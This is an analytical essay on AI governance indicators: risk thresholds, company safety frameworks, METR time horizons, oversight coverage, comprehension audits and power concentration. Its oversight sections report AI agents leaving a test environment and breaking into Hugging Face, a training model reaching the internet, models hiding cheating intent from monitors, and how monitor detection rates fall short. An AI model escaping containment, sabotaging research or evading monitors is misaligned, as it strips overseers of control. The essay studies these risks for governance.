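**Risk thresholds**, such as the limits *a* and *b* in the governance objective, directly limit the probability and severity of harm. Other industries already use them. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions, and they warn that a binding limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They advise setting a risk threshold, using it to help choose capability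 thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds.

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, sometimes together with company size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation of it can cost the developer up to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in this group. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

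A revenue trigger helps small companies avoid paperwork, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. These triggers determine who has to examine the risk, and none of them stops anyone from training or releasing a model.

### From a tolerable risk to a pair of indicators

Campos and colleagues propose a method for turning a risk threshold into measurements a developer can take. The developer first states a risk tolerance, the level of risk it must not exceed. It then writes out, step by step, how a model could cause harm, and asks experts to estimate the probability of each step.

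The result is a pair of thresholds, one on a key risk indicator and one on a key control indicator. The risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measures danger. The control indicator, such as how hard the model is to steal, measures the strength of the safeguards. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must also reach its own.

Their example, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain a security level of 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (They wrote "damages below $500M", which must be a slip.)

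They do not give the steps between these numbers, but a simple case with invented figures shows how the method works. Suppose the only route to the damage is a criminal gang stealing the model. Let s be the yearly probability of theft, and c the probability that a gang with the model causes the damage. The developer needs:

s × c ≤ 0.01

If experts put c at 20% for a model that scores 60%, s can be at most 5%. Security level 3 is good enough only if it makes theft that unlikely. If the next model scores 80% and c rises to 50%, the limit on s falls to 2%, and the developer needs better security.

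The calculation also works in reverse. A developer whose best security leaves a 5% chance of theft must keep c at or below 20%. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position, because they have few safeguards against the gravest risks and can mainly vary capability. If a developer cannot reach the required level of control, it must pause development.

This method is much better than choosing a test score by guesswork, but it depends on a reliable estimate of c. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to real harm is still difficult. For loss of control, c would be the probability that a system with a given score takes irrecoverable control once it escapes, and there are no cases from which to estimate it. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the concerned and skeptical forecasters' estimates of the overall risk differed by a factor of more than 100.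 If they disagreed only about c, their limits on how often a system could be allowed to escape would differ by the same factor.

### What companies have committed to

Company frameworks rarely contain a risk tolerance of this kind. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition.

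A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, 75% on governance, and only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but no company has a good threshold-setting method for the others to copy.

The assessors are not neutral about their criteria, which come from the framework by Campos and colleagues. Three people, including Campos, worked on both papers. Low scores therefore partly measure how far companies are from that proposal. The scores also cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Still, readers can check whether a company's framework contains a numerical risk tolerance without agreeing on how to weight 65 criteria.

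The large companies set their thresholds in different ways:

- **OpenAI** tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. Autonomous replication is only a research category, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, because OpenAI did not yet have good enough ways to evaluate it. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a heading for loss of control.
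- **Anthropic** rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month.
- **Google DeepMind** uses "critical capability levels". Its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* includes levels of instrumental reasoning at which the company could no longer rule out a model undermining human control.
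- **Meta**, in its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model can therefore become more acceptable because a rival's model already offers the same help.
- **xAI** used a test score for loss of control in its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*. A model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

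Google DeepMind's levels come closest to the inability argument, since they describe the capabilities a model would need to escape control. xAI's limit is on behaviour, so a highly capable model could satisfy it.

### Astra reaches "Critical"

In April 2025, a commentator called OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this threshold. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra had reached it.

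OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction at every stage. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Two days later, the company began a limited release of the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

Given Astra's designation, OpenAI can no longer claim that Astra is unable to break into well-protected systems. That was one of the easier ways to argue that it can't take control from people. A case for Astra's safety now has to rest on other missing abilities, on safeguards that would stop it, or on evidence that it would not try. The designation does not mean that Astra can take control, which would require much more than hacking.

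Timing also matters, because a check before public release comes too late if the danger arises in the laboratory. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that recent high-profile incidents involved models that the public could not use. OpenAI has shifted some of its attention to earlier stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concerns safeguards throughout training, and *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal use and external release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its framework as its models approached the thresholds.

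### METR's time horizon

OpenAI's thresholds each cover one kind of ability. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure something more general. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a person needs for a task, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. β determines how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

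METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, and later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

A steady trend makes a leading indicator useful for planning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and several cited the time horizon as a milestone. One said that if the trend was real, "you can put it on a calendar". He thought a horizon of 40 hours might be five doublings away, which would take 20 months at four months per doubling.

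METR may be unable to tell when a model reaches that threshold. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had already estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR has too few very long tasks, so it has to infer a long horizon from how often a model fails shorter ones. For example, suppose β is 0.6 and METR has 30 tasks that take people four hours. A model with a horizon of 16 hours should complete about 21 of them, and a model with a horizon of 64 hours about 25. Luck could easily account for a difference of four tasks, yet the difference in horizons would represent eight months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

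METR could add longer tasks, but timing a 40-hour task takes a person a full working week. Even an exact time horizon would leave out a lot, including how reliable a system must be to pose a given threat. Completing half of all tasks may be plenty for an attacker who can keep trying, but far too little for an AI system whose first failure would expose it.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that does not need a supply of harder tasks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that its developers kept out of training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction.

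The second column of the table assumes natural logarithms, and gives the corresponding (geometric) average of p.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability for the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transform work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
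| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also improves when developers find more efficient training methods. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it much better than compute alone, but was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing AI development.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements near it could bring large gains in ability. Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training, including step-by-step reasoning.

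The omission of later training is the most serious of these for a safety limit, because a company could keep its perplexity constant and still make its models much more capable. The table also shows how little we can predict from a given value. OpenAI learned what its models could do below 0.8 by building them, so it would be hard to connect a limit of 0.7 with any particular danger.

### Concrete red lines

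The trouble with perplexity is an example of a more general objection to red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. When Field and colleagues asked about red lines, their interviewees were divided. A forecasting researcher told them, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes". He meant decoupled from what people fear, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems keep building better AI systems.

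The threshold "no autonomous self-improvement" describes the fear of losing control quite well, but a company and a regulator could argue for years about whether a model had crossed it. "No time horizon above 40 hours" is much easier to check, but a model could exceed it and be harmless, or stay below it and be dangerous with the right tools. xAI's limit on MASK is an extreme case of a threshold that is easy to check but poorly matched to the fear, since people who fear losing control aren't worried about whether a model lies 49% or 51% of the time in a test.

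The interviews don't show how common this view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, ten of whom they found through contacts and recommendations. But the argument is good regardless of who makes it, and it applies to every numerical indicator.

Vague limits are not necessarily better, because a company that is behind schedule will find it easier to reinterpret the word "autonomous" than a test score. One interviewee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some interviewees preferred mandatory reporting to fixed limits, but reports alone don't constrain anyone. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, and OpenAI publishes similar figures, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has proposed a value at which such figures would trigger a limit.

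### A ceiling on something that rarely falls

Unlike most things that policies limit, AI capability is hard to bring back down once it has crossed a threshold. A government that exceeds its pollution cap can close a power plant. If a company deletes a model it has trained, others still know that such a model is possible, and better methods make it cheaper for them to build one. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who steals the model can often train the refusals away.

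Suppose a governance objective includes the ceiling C(π) ≤ t, where C is the capability of the most advanced AI system under policy π. As long as C is below t and rising, the ceiling will eventually require a halt to development. If C has already passed t, almost every policy violates the ceiling, including stopping immediately. The regulator then cannot use the objective to choose a policy and needs another rule.

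The usual replacement is a conditional one:

C(π) ≤ t, or S(π) ≥ s

S is the strength of the safeguards, and s is the strength required above the capability threshold t. This is the if-then rule that Campos and colleagues propose, and it is how OpenAI treated Astra. Once the most advanced system is above t, the threshold no longer gives advance warning, and only the requirement S(π) ≥ s still constrains anyone.

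A halt would be reasonable if no available safeguard could make systems above t safe enough. A planner who puts survival and human control ahead of welfare would have to accept the welfare lost by halting. OpenAI's leaders now accept some form of limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits for perplexity and other measures, and not to pass them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

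His proposal would set a temporary ceiling, halting progress at a known point and stating what has to happen before it resumes. But he has not named a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Developers would also still need a way to measure whether their monitoring was good enough to lift the ceiling.

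## Oversight coverage

Once a model has passed a capability threshold, its developer can meet the constraint only through safeguards, so the strength of those safeguards also becomes an indicator. For AI systems that act on their own, the most direct measure is oversight coverage, which is the share of their consequential actions that go through a working check while the result can still be changed. The check might be a person who approves each change to a company's code, or a program that screens every command before an AI agent runs it.

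Coverage is the product of three quantities:

coverage = m × d × r

Here, m is the share of actions that a person or program checks, d is the chance that a check notices a serious fault, and r is the chance that someone can still intervene after noticing it. Suppose m is 99%, d is 80% and r is 90%:

0.99 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71

If the AI systems commit 100 serious faults a day, about 29 get through. One gets through because nobody checked it, about 20 because the check missed them, and about eight because staff noticed them too late.

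The company could truthfully announce that it monitors 99% of its AI systems' actions, but many readers would wrongly take this to mean that only one fault in 100 gets through. Checking the last 1% of actions would stop less than one more fault a day. Raising d from 80% to 95% would stop 13 more a day, but d is much harder to measure than m, so companies tend to publish m.

The value of m can be misleading, because faults may be more common in the actions that nobody checks. If the unchecked 1% of actions comes from old tools and unusual set-ups, it might contain 20% of the serious faults. The correct value of m would then be 80% rather than 99%, and coverage would be 58%.

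### Demand for oversight

Coverage is a share, so it doesn't measure how much there is to oversee. If the company triples the work it gives to AI systems and nothing else changes, the systems will commit 300 serious faults a day. Coverage will still be 71%, but 86 faults will get through instead of 29. To keep the number at 29, the company would have to raise coverage to about 90%. A lexical constraint should therefore limit the number of serious faults that get through, with coverage as one of the inputs.

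Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to describe this. They study companies that use AI systems to do AI research, and they count two things as oversight: understanding the research process, and exercising informed control over it. Their account has four parts:

- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight the work needs.
- **Oversight capacity** is what the company could provide with its expertise, staff time and tools.
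- **Achieved oversight** is what the company actually does. It can fall short of capacity because checks cost money or because staff are careless.
- **The oversight gap** is demand minus achieved oversight.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap in oversight. An AI system that writes routine code frees researchers to check more of its work, and it leaves detailed logs that help them do so. But the company may use the savings to employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. AI systems also produce more work to check each day, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision, since the next model could be a much bigger jump than the last.

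Chan and colleagues do not say how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much research speed to give up for safety. They instead track changes in the demand for oversight. A regulator could use their metrics to see that the gap between demand and actual oversight is growing, but to set a limit on that gap, the regulator would need another source for the absolute level of demand.

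### Metrics that lead and metrics that lag

Five of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics bear most directly on whether people are keeping up with AI systems' work. They don't rate each metric's timing, but it follows from what the company would record.

| Metric | What the company records | Leads or lags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which actions AI systems may take, and what human approval each needs | Leads, because permission comes before use | Practice may be looser than the written rules |
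| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run, and who checked it | Lags the decision, but can lead its effects | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researcher time | Hours spent reviewing AI work, compared with other research tasks | Lags automation, but can lead the faults that rushed reviewers miss | Hours do not measure attention |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging experiments | Lags the attempt, but can lead a more serious one | AI systems may hide attempts, so the count may be too low |
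| Retrospectives | Defects in samples of AI work, how closely people had reviewed it, and when the defects came to light | Lags, sometimes by a long time | Checks that missed a defect once may keep missing it |

Permissions are the best of these for early warning. If a company decides that agents may launch large training runs without approval, demand for oversight rises on the day the rule changes, before any agent has launched one. A regulator could also turn a permission into a limit, such as "a named person must approve every large training run". The limit would achieve little if that person approved everything without reading it, so the regulator would need some of the slower metrics as well.

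Retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap directly. If reviewers are as strict as last year but find twice as much defective AI work, then demand for oversight has grown and achieved oversight hasn't kept up. By then, the defective work is already in use and may have gone into training the next model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics have this problem, because they measure automation that has already happened and there may be much less time to act by the time the results look alarming.

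The metrics are more useful together. A rise in AI's role in major decisions might be harmless if its work is getting more reliable, but would be a good reason to slow down if the defect rate is also growing.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is one of the most detailed disclosures so far. Its best-known figure, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, concerns demand for oversight. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). AI "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February, so demand for oversight has probably risen quickly.

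Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

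On these figures, m is 100% for the agents concerned, and r should be high for the first monitor because it acts before the action takes effect. The figures don't include d, the share of serious faults the monitor detects, and d can't be worked out from the block rate alone. If all 21,000 blocks in August were correct, the monitor missed about 5,000 serious faults at a detection rate of 80%, or 21,000 at a rate of 50%.

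The measures Anthropic wants other companies to adopt have the same gap. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists them as how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes, and how often the monitors flag something. The amount monitored is m, and review time affects r. The flag rate depends on both d and how often agents misbehave, so nobody can work out d from it alone.

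Chan and colleagues propose estimating d by instructing an AI system to undermine research in a controlled copy of a company's working environment and counting how many attempts the monitors catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimate of d is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If m is 99% and r is 90%, coverage is then between about 60% and 79%. The interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that a system acting on instructions behaves differently from one that misbehaves unprompted, which could make the true d much lower.

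OpenAI's stated coverage has also reached 100% for its main research activities. In October 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex. METR, an outside reviewer, estimated that in the summer the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two claims are compatible because the review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes.

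The width of METR's range for m matters as much as its level. The range spans 19 percentage points, even though METR had a researcher inside the company with access to code, documents and staff. With the values of d and r from the first example, this range would put coverage between 54% and 68%.

OpenAI has published more about r than most companies. Business Today reports that OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

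Those times would easily be fast enough to stop an attack that takes 30 hours, but not damage that takes ten minutes. The September incident is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI ran the replay already knowing what had happened at Hugging Face. To estimate r, a company would have to compare its response times with how quickly each kind of fault causes irreversible harm.

Part of d depends on whether monitors can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's reviewer models examine the written reasoning of the models they monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often openly stated their intention to cheat in their written reasoning, but that penalising them for revealing this intention led them to hide it. If a model's reasoning became less readable, coverage would therefore fall even if the published share of monitored actions stayed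 the same.

None of these numbers triggers a limit at either company, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of them measures whether staff understand the work. The closest measure is how often people intervene in an agent's task, but someone can intervene because the result looks wrong without knowing how the agent produced it.

### Understanding is a separate quantity

High oversight coverage does not show that a company could recover from a loss of control. A company could stop nearly every serious fault and still employ nobody who can explain how its newest model works or why its engineers trained it that way. Recovery takes somebody who can notice the problem, decide to reverse it and carry out the decision. Automated monitors help with noticing, but people who no longer understand their own systems will struggle with the other two steps.

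Bodkin and colleagues cite some evidence that this understanding is declining. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned a new programming library. Using AI made them worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average didn't save them a significant amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Learners and experts may respond differently to AI help, and Selsam is one person, so neither is strong evidence about AI companies in general.

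Their own study is much larger, covering 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which other people can review and comment on before anyone merges them. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, the share that a person reviewed barely changed, from about 78% to 79%, but reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell from 3.96 to 1.82. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was 1.44 in June 2026.

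In the coverage formula, m stayed about the same and d may well have fallen. A project that reported only its review rate would have looked as careful in 2026 as in 2024.

The fall in comments is a little less dramatic than it looks. The study's monthly data imply that, among pull requests without detectable AI use, comments per reviewed request fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. The rest of the drop came from requests getting about two-thirds longer. The study did not exclude computer-generated files, so some of the extra lines may need little reading. Reviewers may also leave more of the commenting to AI tools. The data are good evidence that human reviewers are spreading their attention more thinly, but they don't measure whether reviewers understood what they approved.

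Human review fell more steeply for accounts that submit code in bulk. Among 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, people reviewed about half of the requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged requests rose from 5% to 15%. In projects that were active throughout, however, the review rate in June 2026 was 44%, so much of the fall came from other projects. Bodkin and colleagues picked these accounts by volume alone and do not claim that AI wrote their code.

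### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly, by asking people to explain their work. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. The contribution may consist of hundreds of separate code changes or agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer questions about all of it. Auditors may choose a contribution at random, because it is important, or because people have mostly stopped commenting on the team's code.

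The auditors study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination. The team may use software to find and display material, but its members have to answer from their own understanding, and the auditors ask follow-up questions when an answer seems superficial.

No single person has to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one person has to give an adequate answer, and the standard varies with the subject:

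- The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made along the way.
- It needs good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the field as a whole can explain.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for fixing a gap in a less important area. After a failure, the team has to stop developing the contribution, and the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

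A hypothetical case in the proposal shows what an audit could find that ordinary metrics would miss. A five-person team has built a tool that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well. When asked what happens if a test run stops early, he says the tool leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the tool replaces the missing scores with average ones, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether an unfinished run has ever won, and the team fails the audit.

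A clean audit record is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when it covers more audits. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. After 17 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a regulator would need about 300 passes in a row. That would take a pair of auditors almost three years at the two audits a week that Bodkin and colleagues plan for a pilot. Targeting the most worrying contributions would find problems sooner, but the results wouldn't estimate the overall failure rate.

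One great advantage of comprehension audits over the other metrics is that a bad result stops something. They should also remain fairly useful when companies try to improve their results. The obvious ways for a team to pass are to learn how its work functions or to take on less at once, and both would help with the underlying problem.

No AI company has tried them, though. Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rules immature, and one aim of the pilot is to test whether two auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings. An outside auditor may also lack independence because it depends on the company for revenue or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a legal requirement under which the company cannot choose its auditor.

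### Whether AI could do the overseeing

A natural objection is that people are the wrong supervisors. Chan and colleagues note that AI tools might check AI work more effectively and more cheaply than people can. Supervisors can also monitor AI agents constantly, which no employee would tolerate. Losing sight of details isn't always dangerous. Programmers stopped writing in machine code decades ago, and higher-level languages let them build much more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

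People cannot feasibly review every individual action an AI takes. Spending ten seconds on each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor analysed in August would take about 17,000 full-time staff. OpenAI raised a similar concern about the quality of review in 2025, calling it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. Without an AI monitor, there would often be no check at all.

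The comparison with programming languages is weaker. A compiler, which translates a higher-level language into low-level instructions, has a precisely defined job, and engineers can test whether it has done that job correctly. An AI monitor's job, to notice anything seriously wrong, is not precisely defined. The monitor may also share blind spots with the system it watches, especially if the same company trained both.

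How much a second reviewer raises d depends heavily on whether it shares the first reviewer's blind spots. Suppose one AI reviewer notices 80% of serious faults. A second reviewer that is equally good and makes independent mistakes would raise d to 96%, but one that misses exactly the same faults would leave d at 80%. A human reviewer who is much worse overall, but notices half of the faults the AI missed, would raise d to 90%. Human reviewers can therefore improve coverage without being better than AI monitors, as long as they make different mistakes.

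Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown it to be adequate. They know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight (methods for helping people supervise systems that outperform them) in production. AI also increasingly writes the monitoring software, and somebody has to understand that software well enough to know that it works.

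The burden of proof seems right for a constraint that overrides welfare, but companies have strong reasons to shift it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and Bodkin and colleagues quote its prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. Replacing human reviewers with good AI reviewers could remove that bottleneck and raise coverage while leaving the company dependent on systems nobody there can check or repair. That would be a form of the passive loss of control that Barrett and colleagues describe, so a governance objective needs limits on both failures of human understanding and faults that get past review.

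## Concentration of power and the influence people keep

A company could oversee its AI systems perfectly and still use them to take away everyone else's say over the future. Or many companies could share AI widely and fairly, while people handed it so many decisions that nobody had much influence left. An objective that protects human control has to cover both cases. They need different indicators, because measures of how concentrated power is among people can stay the same while the total power people hold shrinks.

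### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. For four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If the two largest firms merge, the shares become 70%, 20% and 10%, and the index rises to 5,400. A monopoly scores 10,000, and n equal firms score 10,000/n. US authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800.

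The index depends on which market the analyst measures. Suppose the four firms sell insurance and all rely on one supplier's AI model to set prices and settle claims. The index for the insurance market is still 3,000, because the firms are separate and their shares haven't changed, even though the supplier could change how the whole market behaves overnight. The index for the market in AI models for insurers is 10,000, because one supplier has all of it.

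AI's supply chain is similarly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Those shares alone imply an HHI of at least about 6,900 for AI chips and 8,100 for advanced semiconductors. An index that covers only the companies that build AI models would not capture the concentration in either market.

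### Owning compute and using it

The best data on who controls AI are about compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts different chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents based on their top speeds, which are only a rough guide to their usefulness. Its data also don't cover every owner.

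A combined share for five companies doesn't determine the HHI. The five would contribute about 1,000 points if they had equal shares, but about 2,700 if one had 51% and the others 5% each. Epoch AI puts Google's share at around a quarter and Meta's at roughly 10%, which implies an HHI of at least about 1,160. If the concern is what a government could force its companies to do, it makes more sense to group the owners by home country. All five companies are American, so the same data then give an HHI of at least 5,000.

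The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, more tentatively, that the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

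Renting can shift control of computing power from one company to another without changing the ownership figures. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. xAI still owns it, but Anthropic decides what runs there. Counting owners is therefore the right way to track the risk that a landlord will cut off its tenants, but tracking the risk that one developer will build an unbeatable AI system requires counting users instead.

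The users could become much more concentrated in a few years. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after five years it is:

20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

Epoch AI calls this naive because chip production might not keep up. It still shows that a regulator who set a limit at, say, 50% could go from being comfortably below it to being too late to act in about three years.

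### Power of one group over another

Compute is a resource, and having a resource isn't the same as having power over somebody. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose measuring the power that one group has over another. Their groups are technology companies, governments, academia and civil society, and they describe each relationship on four main dimensions:

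- Bases are the resources that a group can draw on, such as money, data or compute.
- Means are the ways it uses them, such as funding research or passing a law.
- Scope is the set of things the other group does that it can influence.
- Degree is how much it changes the probability of each of those things.

They would also record what it costs one group to apply pressure and what it costs the other to go along.

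Suppose a company gives a university free computing time, and the gift lowers the chance that the university publishes a study criticising the company from 60% to 20%. The base is compute, the means is the gift, the scope is the university's research, and the degree is 40 percentage points. An HHI for compute would measure only the base.

The degree is the hardest part to measure, because nobody observes what the university would have done without the gift. The index has no values yet. Kim and colleagues suggest having a panel of experts choose the indicators over several rounds of surveys. They don't want anyone to push the index to zero, since governments ought to have some powers that companies lack, so it would be more useful for monitoring than as a limit. Because the index compares groups of people, it wouldn't show if all of them lost power to AI systems at once.

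### Why a ceiling on concentration can backfire

A ceiling only makes sense if less is safer, and for concentration people disagree about that.

The case for spreading power out is that it makes a takeover harder. Historically, rulers have needed generals, officials and intelligence services, and any of these could refuse an order or stage a coup. Stead and Hobbs point out that loyal AI systems could do those jobs, so a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. A company's leader could escape the control of the board and senior executives in the same way. If only one or two organisations have the most capable AI, very few people could stop them.

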